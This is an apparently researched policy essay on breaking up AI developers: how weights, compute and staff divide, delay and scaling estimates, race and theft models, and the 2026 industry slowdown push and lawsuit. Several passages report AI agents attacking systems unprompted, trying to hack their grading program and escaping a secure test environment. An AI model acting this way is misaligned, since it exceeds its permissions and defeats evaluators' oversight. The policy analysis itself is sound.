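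Anthropic objected in February 2025, telling the court that losing Google's support would make it harder to raise money and would help OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. The Justice Department dropped the demand the following month, saying that evidence from AI companies and others had shown that a ban on such investments could have unintended consequences in a developing industry. It asked instead that Google give advance notice of future AI investments.

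This episode supports Barnett's argument against restricting investment by large technology companies. It is weaker evidence about AI shareholdings in general, because the case was about search and the government never had to test whether Google's stake made Anthropic compete less hard.

Such a sale would also be easier now. In early 2025 Anthropic was private, and a forced sale might have driven down the value of its shares when it needed to raise money. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so Google could now sell its shares gradually to the public or hand them to its own shareholders, as du Pont did. But Anthropic would still be committed to renting Google's computing power, so selling the shares would remove only one of the ties between the two companies.

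### What lasting breakups had in common

Breakups have tended to last longer when they had several of the following features. There are too few cases to show which feature matters most, and some breakups lasted without having all of them.

- **Viable successors.** IG Farben's main successors could each operate alone from the start, unlike most fragments of Japan's great trading companies.
- **Limits on lines of business.** The limits in the Bell decree helped to keep the separated businesses apart, at the cost of a long queue of requests for exceptions.
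- **Control of later mergers.** The film decrees made the separated cinema chains ask a court for permission before they bought more cinemas. The German banks reunited once the law no longer kept them apart.
- **A supervisor with enough staff.** The delays in the Bell case show how easily a supervisor can fall behind. A supervisor of AI companies would also need engineers who could tell whether two successors were secretly sharing models, data or computing power.

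## How an AI developer or its computing power could be divided

A court that broke up OpenAI would have to decide what each successor received. In earlier breakups, courts mostly divided refineries, brands, cinemas and telephone exchanges, each of which could go to only one company. Some of an AI developer's most valuable assets can be copied in full to every successor, and its researchers can refuse to join the company the court chooses for them.

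### A developer's assets

| Asset | How it divides | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and code | Every successor can have a full copy | The successors start with identical products, and each must guard its copy |
| Compute | Each successor gets less | Large groups of chips lose value when split |
| Researchers | They choose where to work | Most could join the same successor |
| Data | Every successor can have a copy, if licences and privacy law allow it | Permissions may cover only the original company |
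| Contracts | The other parties may have to agree | Suppliers can demand better terms |
| Security teams | Each successor gets fewer people | Two companies need protection instead of one |
| Brand and users | One successor gets the name | The other has to win its own customers |

Compute is physically easy to divide, but it may be worth less once divided. Anthropic, for instance, had the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips at one Amazon campus in Indiana at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). It also rented Google and Nvidia chips. A court could give one successor the Amazon chips and the other the Google chips, but both would then have to adapt software written for several kinds of chip. If the successors instead shared every site, each would have a smaller training cluster than Anthropic had, and both would depend on the same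 data center owners.

Researchers are even harder to divide. California, where most of these companies are based, doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. If the people who know how to run a large training project all preferred one successor company, the other would have the weights but might struggle to build the next model. A decree could bar the successors from recruiting each other's staff for a few years, but that would hurt employees who had done nothing wrong, and who could still leave for Google or Meta.

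Data may matter more than the code. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public datasets and training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs and training methods. These experiments were tiny compared with a frontier training run, and frontier developers use private data. Still, a successor company that received the weights but not the data would probably fall behind quickly. The data is easy to copy, but a publisher may have licensed its archive to one named company, and users who shared their conversations with OpenAI did not agree to share them with another.

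A developer's contracts involve outside parties whom the court may have no power over. For example, Anthropic has promised its cloud suppliers minimum payments based on an expectation of rapid growth. If a court split Anthropic, the suppliers would want to know which successor owed the money, and they could use the renegotiation to raise prices or demand shares.

### Two holders of the same model

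When an oil company with ten refineries splits in two, the successors divide the ten refineries between them. An AI model can be copied, so if a developer splits in two and both successors get its best model, two companies immediately have the capability that only one had before.

IG Farben's patents are the closest precedent, since every successor could use them. But a company needed a chemical plant to profit from a patent, while anyone with a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) draws a similar contrast between weights and hardware and notes that leaked weights spread at no extra cost. The same goes for distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers.

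Full copies would greatly help competition. Each of an AI developer's successors would start with a product as good as the best on the market, unlike some of Standard Oil's successors and most fragments of Japan's trading companies. The successors could also compete everywhere from the start, because software is not tied to a region.

A court that wanted only one company to hold the model's weights could give them to one successor and require it to sell the other successor access to the model for a few years. The second company would then depend on its closest competitor, and the court would have to monitor the quality of that access. Alternatively, the court could give both companies an older model but only one of them the newest. The other would start some months behind, which may be tolerable because followers in this industry often catch up.

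Giving each successor company a copy of the model's weights would make them equal competitors only for a while. Models become outdated quickly, so after a year or so the companies' competitive positions would depend mainly on their compute, data and staff.

### Splitting one developer in two

If a court had divided OpenAI at the end of 2025 into two companies, each with a copy of the weights and half the compute, each company would have had the equivalent of about 870,000 H100s. That is more than SpaceXAI used at the time, a little less than Meta's frontier laboratory used, and about twice what all of OpenAI had a year earlier.

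This is the only one of the main designs that directly adds a frontier developer. As calculated earlier, it would lower the concentration index for compute used by the five American frontier developers from about 2,220 to 1,810. Other measures of concentration would hardly change. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, puts the index at only about 490 for organisations that produce frontier models worldwide. If a developer had a tenth of that market, splitting it in half would lower the index by 50 points. The study's index by country rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026 as the United States and China moved further ahead of other countries. Splitting an American company into two American companies would not change that index.

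The brand would probably be hard to divide because only one successor could be called ChatGPT. A court might therefore give that company the consumers and the other the business customers. The two would then not compete at first, much like the regional oil companies after the 1911 breakup of Standard Oil. They would be more likely to compete soon, though, because a company with a leading model can launch a consumer app far faster than an oil company could build refineries in a new region.

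The successors could reunite without a formal merger if one hired the other's staff. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the employees of Inflection, a small AI developer, and paid a reported $650 million, mostly to license its models. Google did something similar that August with Character.AI, whose founders had worked at Google. Inflection and Character.AI continued to exist, but without the people who had built their models. Britain's competition authority decided that the Inflection deal counted as a merger but allowed it.

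A decree that only forbade one successor from buying the other's shares would not cover such deals. The decree would also have to treat hiring a whole team or licensing a main model as an acquisition, while leaving individual employees free to move. Hiring a team is hard to distinguish from hiring individuals. In 2025 Meta recruited top researchers one at a time with enormous pay offers, and a successor with more money could hire away the other's staff in the same way.

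### Separating clouds and chips from models

Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat whose Seattle district includes Amazon's headquarters, has proposed the newest plan for vertical separation. Her *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) describes a federal charter that every AI company would need to do business in the United States. Its rules combine safety requirements with structural separation. The plan would also split AI from the large technology platforms, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). When an interviewer asked on 1 December 2026 whether Amazon Web Services would have to sell either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems, Jayapal said it would, according to Saxena's *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure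 and Systems* (2026).

Amazon would probably keep the cloud and sell the models, since the cloud earns far more. Google's choice would be harder. Epoch AI reports that about half of Google's compute for machine learning goes to its cloud business, and that DeepMind shares the rest with other internal uses, such as recommendations. The cloud half includes chips that run Google's Gemini models for business customers, and those chips could go to either side of the split.

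If half of Google's chips went with the cloud business and half stayed with the parent, Google's 25% share of the world's AI compute would become two shares of 12.5%. The index for compute ownership would fall by about 310 points, from at most 1,390 to roughly 1,080, but the number of frontier developers would stay the same.

Separating chip design from the rest of Google might do more for competition. Google's TPUs are among the few serious alternatives to Nvidia's chips, but Google mostly uses them itself. An independent TPU company would want to sell to everyone, which could make the AI chip market less concentrated. None of the other breakups described here would do that. The new company would still depend on the same outside factories as its competitors.

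Long contracts are the easiest way to undo vertical separation. A model business that left Amazon would need chips immediately and would probably sign a supply agreement with its former parent. If the agreement lasted ten years, gave the model business priority access to new chips, and paid the cloud company a share of its sales, the two would have much the same interests as before. A decree could limit contracts to two or three years, but lenders want a long commitment from a tenant before they finance a data centre, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that a very large one takes about two years just to build.

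New combinations of cloud companies and AI developers can also form after a separation. SpaceX absorbed xAI and then rented Anthropic all of Colossus 1, xAI's first large data centre in Memphis, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for this and part of a second site. SpaceX therefore develops frontier AI and also rents computing power to a competitor, although few people would have called it a cloud company in 2024. A law that named Amazon, Google and Microsoft would not cover SpaceX, while one that applied to any company renting out chips would, but might also discourage developers from renting out capacity they don't need.

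### Selling the shareholdings

A government could force the cloud and chip companies to sell their stakes in AI developers without breaking up any company. This would be the simplest option to carry out, particularly for Anthropic, whose shares now trade publicly. The Justice Department once asked for such a sale by Google but withdrew the request.

The sale would reduce common ownership without changing the ordinary concentration index. Common ownership matters because a company that owns part of two competing developers, as Amazon does with OpenAI and Anthropic, gains less when one takes customers from the other.

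Forcing Google to sell its stake in Anthropic could backfire if Google kept both its cloud and a competing model. By the vertical arithmetic described earlier, the stake weakens Google's motive to treat Anthropic badly, so selling it would make mistreatment more tempting. The sale makes more sense alongside vertical separation than in place of it.

Cross-investment can return in other forms. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, which prepared training data for several developers. Meta gained no voting control, but Scale's chief executive left to lead Meta's new AI laboratory. In December 2025 Nvidia paid a reported $20 billion to license technology from Groq, a smaller competitor that designed chips for running models, and to hire much of its leadership, including its founder. A ban on buying shares would not have covered the Groq deal.

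A supplier could also replace its shares with a loan, or with discounted computing in return for part of the developer's revenue. A lasting rule would have to cover any payment that rises with the developer's success. Ordinary suppliers often have such arrangements too, so the rule would need exceptions, and companies would try to fit their deals into those exceptions.

### How long halving the compute would delay a developer

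Because compute is the main asset that a breakup divides rather than copies, it gives a rough way to estimate the delay. Suppose a developer's training compute grows by a factor of *g* each year. If it starts at *C*, then after *t* years it is *C* × *g*^*t*. A successor with half as much is always where the undivided company would have been *d* years earlier:

½ × *C* × *g*^*t* = *C* × *g*^(*t* − *d*), so *g*^*d* = 2 and *d* = ln 2 / ln *g*.

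At *g* = 4, the delay is six months. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which would make the delay 5.2 months. Its 90% interval is four to six times a year, which gives a delay of 4.6 to 6 months. The current growth rate is less certain than the long-run average because developers publish little about their recent training runs.

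| Growth per year | What has grown at this rate | Delay from halving |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | Training compute of frontier language models since 2020 | 5.2 months |
| 4× | OpenAI's total compute, 2023 to 2025 | 6.0 months |
| 3× | The world's stock of AI compute in 2025 | 7.6 months |
| 2.5× | Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 9.1 months |

The lower rows may become more relevant. Developers have increased their compute faster than the world's supply of chips has grown by taking a larger share of that supply, and Epoch AI expects this to become impossible within a few years. Halving a developer's compute would then delay it longer than it would now.

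Better methods shorten the delay. If they halve the cost of training to a given standard every eight months, as Goldstein and Salib estimate, each chip can do about 2.8 times as much each year. If compute also grows fivefold each year, *g* is about 14 and the delay is 3.1 months. The earlier estimate of eight months assumed that methods improved but compute stayed constant. Both figures assume that the successor learns of new methods as early as the undivided company would have.

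A successor could also train for longer. With half the chips, a four-month training run would take eight months and produce the same model four months late, which is close to the other estimates. But there is less and less room to do this, because frontier training runs are already getting longer. Epoch AI finds that their length has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. It expects them to reach nine months around 2027, and longer runs probably aren't worthwhile.

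### How much worse the model would be

Researchers describe the effect of compute with *scaling laws*, formulas that predict a model's *loss* from its size and the amount of text it trains on. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated the best-known scaling law from 240 training runs by Google DeepMind:

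*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01 / *N*^0.3478 + 2085.43 / *D*^0.3658.

*N* is the number of weights, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The loss cannot fall below the first term, however much compute is used. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. Compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, and if a developer divides it optimally between model size and training text, the sum of those two terms is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.178. Halving compute therefore increases their sum by about 13% (2^0.178 ≈ 1.13).

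Total loss rises much less because most of it is the floor. For a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about the size of the largest that Epoch AI knows of, the formula gives a loss of 1.864. Halving the compute raises that by 0.3%, to 1.870. However, this run is far larger than any of the 240 used to fit the formula. At 10²¹ operations, much closer to the original experiments, halving the compute raises the loss by 2.8%.

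A small change in loss can still matter a lot, because models can improve visibly for years while their loss barely falls. OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that loss fell by only about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year. These figures can't be compared with those from the formula, which is based on different text.

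Loss also covers only *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In the later stage of reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and developers reward good results. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the later model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. These scores appear to come from Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which the best models gain about 14 points a year, so the gap equals about a year and a half of progress. The scaling law therefore suggests that a successor with half the compute could pretrain a nearly equal model, but it doesn't predict how well the successor could train that model afterwards.

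### What these estimates leave out

Developers use most of their compute for things other than the final training run. Suppose a company has 100 units and uses 60 to serve customers, 30 for experiments and 10 for the final training run of its main model (these figures are invented). After a split, each successor has 50 units and half the customers, and uses 30 units to serve them. If it still wants a full-sized final training run, it has 10 units left for experiments, a third of what the undivided company had. The next model might arrive on time, but the one after that would be worse because less research had been done. The two successors would also use a total of 20 units for final training runs, instead of 10.

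AI now does much of the research itself, which makes the loss of compute more serious. In a note for METR, which evaluates AI models, Kwa argues that AI coding tools have probably more than doubled what each researcher achieves (*Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, 2026). His estimate starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. A successor would get a full copy of the model that does this work but only half the chips to run it on, so it would in effect lose half its AI researchers even if every human stayed.

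Some methods also work better at larger scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a made-up example of a technique that is 1.1 times as efficient as the alternative at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If the advantage grew steadily between those points, halving compute would reduce the advantage by about 7%. This would add only slightly to the delay, but it would affect every method of this kind.

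Other omitted factors would shorten the delay. An ordinary breakup wouldn't stop the successors from renting more chips, and two companies with a leading model each could raise a lot of money. But chips are scarce, and Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that rental prices had risen by about 30% that year. If the successors rented more chips, part of the delay would probably move to another developer.

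Rivals would not slow down, so the frontier would be delayed less than the divided company. The successors' delay would also stay at a few months, relative to where the undivided company would have been, as long as their compute kept growing at the same rate as before the breakup.

### A cap on each company's compute

A government could limit compute directly by setting a maximum for each company. A cap of one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would have reduced the computing power of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with little effect on Meta and none on SpaceXAI. The concentration index for the five American frontier developers would have fallen from about 2,220 to 2,050. Splitting OpenAI would have lowered it more, but the cap would not have created a second holder of any developer's model weights.

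The effect of a fixed cap on compute grows over time, unlike that of a breakup. If a developer's compute grows fivefold each year and its methods also improve, its effective compute doubles about 3.8 times a year. If its compute were capped and its methods kept improving at the same pace, its effective compute would double 1.5 times a year. After two years, the capped developer would be about 15 months behind where it would have been without the cap. A developer that a court had split in half would still be about three months behind.

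A cap also affects all the leading companies at once, so none of them gains from another's delay. But in this example, the three largest developers would give up chips equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, enough for two more companies of SpaceXAI's size. Other companies could use those chips to become frontier developers unless the government also limited total computing power.

A developer that reached the computing limit could double its allowance by forming a second company with the same shareholders and giving it a copy of the model's weights. To prevent this, the law would have to count companies with common owners, shared staff or shared models as one, which requires the same supervision as keeping the successors of a broken-up company apart. Enforcing the limit would also require reliable reports from cloud companies about who uses their chips, but Ramzanali's plan would drop a proposed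 duty to report on AI training. A cloud company might report more honestly if it didn't have its own AI laboratory to expose, so separating cloud companies from AI developers could help enforce the limit.

The closest proposal now under discussion would limit loss rather than compute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues for loss as a measure that all developers could share. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. A limit on loss would account for improvements in pretraining methods, which a compute cap misses. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considers loss a much better measure than compute.

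A limit on loss has its own weaknesses. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they get a lower loss per token and would look closer to any limit. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Developers could also cheat. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinitely bad loss but could still be extremely capable. They want auditors to look for subtler versions of this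 trick.

Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a limit on loss. Their main concern is *overhang*, which builds up when developers keep discovering better methods that the limit stops them from fully using. If the limit ends or a company breaks it, capabilities can jump almost to where they would have been without it. A compute cap also creates overhang, perhaps more of it if companies keep building data centres for other purposes that they can quickly switch to training. A breakup produces little overhang because each successor can use everything it has.

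Any limit that companies agreed among themselves could also be challenged under competition law. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). A cap set by Congress would avoid that problem. It would need a new law, as would a breakup for safety reasons, but it wouldn't require dividing a company's staff, contracts or data centres.

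## Whether more independent developers would mean more accidents, misuse and racing

The safety objection to horizontal breakups is that an extra frontier developer would add to the risk of theft and misuse, make the race more dangerous, be one more company that could act rashly, and make it harder for developers to slow down together.

### Theft and misuse

Suppose that *n* companies each have a chance *p* of losing their model weights in a given year, and that one theft makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all of them avoid theft is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one loss is

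1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 5% (an invented figure), this gives 14% for three companies, 23% for five and 26% for six. Splitting one of five leading developers in two would raise the annual probability by about four percentage points.

The increase is larger for the divided company's own model if both successors get a copy. A thief could then steal it from either one, so the chance of theft would rise from 5% to almost 10%.

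Thefts are unlikely to be independent, because developers rent from the same cloud companies, run similar software and attract the same foreign spies. A flaw in a shared system could expose several of them at once. For a given *p*, these links lower the chance that at least one company loses its weights but raise the chance that several do. If every theft hit every company, the yearly risk would be 5% however many companies there were. Two successors would start with the same code and security procedures, so their risks would be closely linked.

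The companies' risks are also unlikely to be equal, and a breakup would change them. Much of the cost of security is fixed. For example, a team that watches for intruders day and night costs about as much at a small company as at a large one. If smaller budgets raised each successor's risk to 8%, the chance of losing the shared model would be 15%, three times the original 5%. The risk from insiders, however, grows with the number of people who have access. If all the risk came from staff, and each successor had half of them, the total would stay near 5%.

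Misuse has a similar weakest-link problem, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack can try every company's model and use the one with the poorest safeguards. If a company were split in two, both successors would start with the same safeguards, but one might later relax them to win customers. The extra danger lasts only until freely available models can do the same things, which currently takes a matter of months.

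### The race model

The best-known argument that extra developers make AI more dangerous comes from the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman mentioned earlier, in which several teams race to develop an AI so powerful that only the first one matters. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates and extends the model.

- Each of *n* teams has a *capability* *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ. This is how fast it could go without precautions.
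- Each team chooses a *safety level* *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI would not cause a disaster.
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.
- *Enmity*, *e*, measures how much teams hate to lose. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's safe victory at 1 − *e*.

Differences in skill mostly decide the race when μ is high, but when it is low, a team can easily overtake a more skilled one by cutting corners.

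Suppose first that every team knows all the teams' capabilities. Then only the top two teams matter. Let Δ be the leader's capability advantage over the second team.

1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can draw level only by choosing *s* − Δ.
2. Overtaking is worth *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*.
3. The second team therefore overtakes if *s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* > Δ/*e*.

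The leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/*e*, or full safety if its lead, Δ, is at least *e*. Extra teams raise the danger because they tend to shrink this lead, which averages μ/(*n* + 1) with *n* teams.

Now suppose that no team knows its own capability or any other team's. All teams then choose the same safety level. A team that lowers it by a small amount *h* increases its chance of winning by *h*/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth *es*. The expected loss is *h*/*n*, because the team's own safety level matters only if it wins. The expected gain and loss are equal at *s* = μ/(*ne*). If that exceeds 1, teams choose full safety.

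The table applies these results to a mild race (*e* = 0.5, μ = 2) and a fierce one (*e* = 1, μ = 1).

| Teams | Chance of disaster: mild race, capabilities unknown | Mild race, capabilities public | Fierce race, capabilities unknown | Fierce race, capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 23% | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 0% | 32% | 67% | 75% |
| 4 | 0% | 39% | 75% | 80% |
| 5 | 20% | 45% | 80% | 83% |
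| 6 | 33% | 50% | 83% | 86% |

These percentages are not forecasts, but the pattern is informative. In a fierce race, two teams already create most of the danger, and adding a sixth team raises it by only two or three percentage points. In a mild race where capabilities are unknown, the risk is zero with two, three or four teams.

An extra team can reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*e*), up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 0.1 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 39% with two teams to 37.5% with three. It falls because the winner of a larger race tends to be more capable, and at low enmity it uses some of the advantage to be careful.

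Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised that knowing more about capabilities tends to make the race more dangerous, as it does in the table. This creates a dilemma for AI policy, because public testing helps outsiders check developers' promises but also shows each developer how close its competitors are.

### What a breakup would do to the race

The model draws every team's capability at random, but a team created by a breakup would not have a random capability. If a court split the leader and gave both successors the same weights and equal shares of everything else, the top two teams would be equally capable, so the gap between them, Δ, would be zero. If capabilities were public, the leader's safety level would then also be zero, whereas a leader that was 0.3 ahead in the mild race could have chosen a safety level of 0.6.

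Real companies have other reasons to be careful, such as avoiding lawsuits and staying in business, so they would not abandon safety entirely. But it still seems to me that having more developers would make each one less cautious. A company that is well ahead can delay a model for more testing and keep its lead. If it were split into two equal successors, each would risk falling behind the other by delaying.

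Splitting the second-place team could have the opposite effect. If both successors were weaker and no other company was close, the leader's advantage would grow and it could be more cautious. In this model, which company a court splits can matter more than how many companies there are.

How closely the successors race also depends on how the company is split. Giving every successor a full copy of the weights would create the strongest competition, which an antitrust court would want, but also the closest race. If only one successor received the newest model, it would keep some of the lead. Having shareholders in common might reduce enmity between the successors, but it would also reduce the competition the breakup was meant to create.

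The successors would also lose computing power and might fall behind other developers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind drove human participants in a simplified game towards unsafe development. This is only weak evidence about companies with boards and lawyers, but it fits the common fear that a company desperate to catch up will skip tests.

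Racing also leaves less time to learn from each generation of AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as the developer can safely handle AI more capable than any it has built. The developer has to hold back when it is about to build AI more capable than it can safely handle. If racing doubles the pace, researchers have half as long to study each generation, and to use it for safety research, before the next one replaces it.

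Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model leaves out accidents by teams that don't win. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading their work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, where he is chief executive. If each developer that trains powerful agents has some chance of such an accident, an extra developer adds to the total risk even if it never leads the race.

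### When one company can decide for everyone

More developers could be dangerous even if none were racing and all meant well. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg made this argument in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but the most optimistic member disagrees and mentions it at a conference, which decides the matter for the whole group.

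Suppose that publishing a model's weights would be harmful, with a value of −1. Each company estimates this value with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if its estimate is positive. A single company would mistakenly publish 16% of the time. The chance that at least one company publishes is 29% with two companies, 58% with five and 65% with six.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should sometimes defer to the group instead of following their own judgement. Companies could also demand stronger evidence before acting. For six companies to be as safe together as one alone, each would have to hold back unless its estimate was above roughly +0.9.

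The argument applies best to irreversible acts that one company can carry out alone, such as publishing weights or a dangerous method. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can withdraw it. The calculation also assumes that companies make independent errors, but two successors staffed by former colleagues would probably share many opinions, at least at first.

Independent decisions can also help when companies are all too timid about publishing a warning, because any one of them can still publish it alone.

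### The attempt to slow down together

In 2026 the leading developers tried to agree on a slower pace. Their attempt is the best available test of whether a few companies can jointly restrain themselves.

In June, Anthropic suggested that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Felstead (2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. In July, according to the Associated Press, senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement in which they described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort.

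Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that in six to twelve months a swarm like OpenAI's might be able to take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
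3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would also admit the evaluators, who would get offices, access badges and company laptops (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

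#### The lawsuit

Six days later, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued all four developers in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers across the country. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies agreed to slow down, mostly through the public statements of 12 September, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable.

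The subscribers oppose a private agreement to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They accept that any company may slow down on its own, and they don't object if the companies ask for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer also argued that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between for-profit companies control its safety.

#### The request for an exemption

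Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. AI companies nevertheless approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

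In the administration's phrase "moat-digging", a moat is business slang for something that keeps competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, had already made the same criticism on 15 September, speaking for himself. He said companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were seeking "barriers to entry" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). President Trump also rejected the calls for regulation.

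The accord that Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September is much weaker. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

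Supporters of breakups opposed the exemption too. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Arnav Rao and Daniel Hanley, who co-wrote the Open Markets Institute's 2024 case for separation, call the request a ruse. They propose an alternative structure for safety talks until Washington has "real leadership". They therefore accept that competitors need to talk about safety, but not that this requires an exemption from antitrust law.

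#### Where the dispute stands

By early December 2026, the companies had the voluntary accord but still no exemption. The lawsuit was less than three months old, and antitrust cases of this kind often take years.

Amodei has since concentrated on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and says it has taken first steps towards the rest. OpenAI also wants a slower pace, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

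### What antitrust law allows

American courts condemn the most harmful kinds of agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, without asking for a justification. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, which weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps it. A shared test for dangerous abilities would probably fall under this rule, but an agreement to release better models more slowly looks more like a cartel that limits output.

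The 1978 case about engineers, described earlier, makes a slowdown hard to defend, because the Supreme Court refused to accept safety as a reason to suppress competition. The companies have a better chance if they argue that they never made an agreement. Four chief executives who publicly support the same idea have not necessarily promised each other anything. But the tobacco case of the 1940s showed that a jury can infer a conspiracy from circumstantial evidence, even without a written contract.

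For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked competition experts whether cooperation on safety needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance. One recalled "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Another feared that if officials accepted safety as an excuse for harming competition, they would soon have to accept other social aims too.

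Several experts recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan they have described. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing procedures leave more room for joint safety work than one would expect from the argument about a waiver.

But a letter would not stop private lawsuits. Customers brought the case against the four developers, and customers can sue even if the Justice Department approves of a plan. For an explicit agreement on pace, companies would probably want either legal protection granted by Congress or a law that orders all of them to slow down, which would make an agreement unnecessary.

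### Whether fewer companies can agree more easily

Nine hours is fast, and twenty companies would almost certainly have taken longer. But the four laboratories endorsed only a direction, without a limit, a date or a penalty. The hard part came afterwards. ABC News lists the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from the president, none of which would be much smaller with four developers than with five.

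Verification may matter more than the number of companies. Under the cartel condition described earlier, with an interest rate of 10%, five equal companies could sustain an agreement if they detected cheating within 2.3 years, and six could if they detected it within 1.9 years. If evaluators inside each company noticed cheating within weeks, adding a sixth company would make little difference. This assumes, as before, that the other companies can still punish one that cheats.

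One company can restrain itself without an agreement with competitors. Fortune reported in September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. If OpenAI had been two companies with the same model, one might have paused while the other continued.

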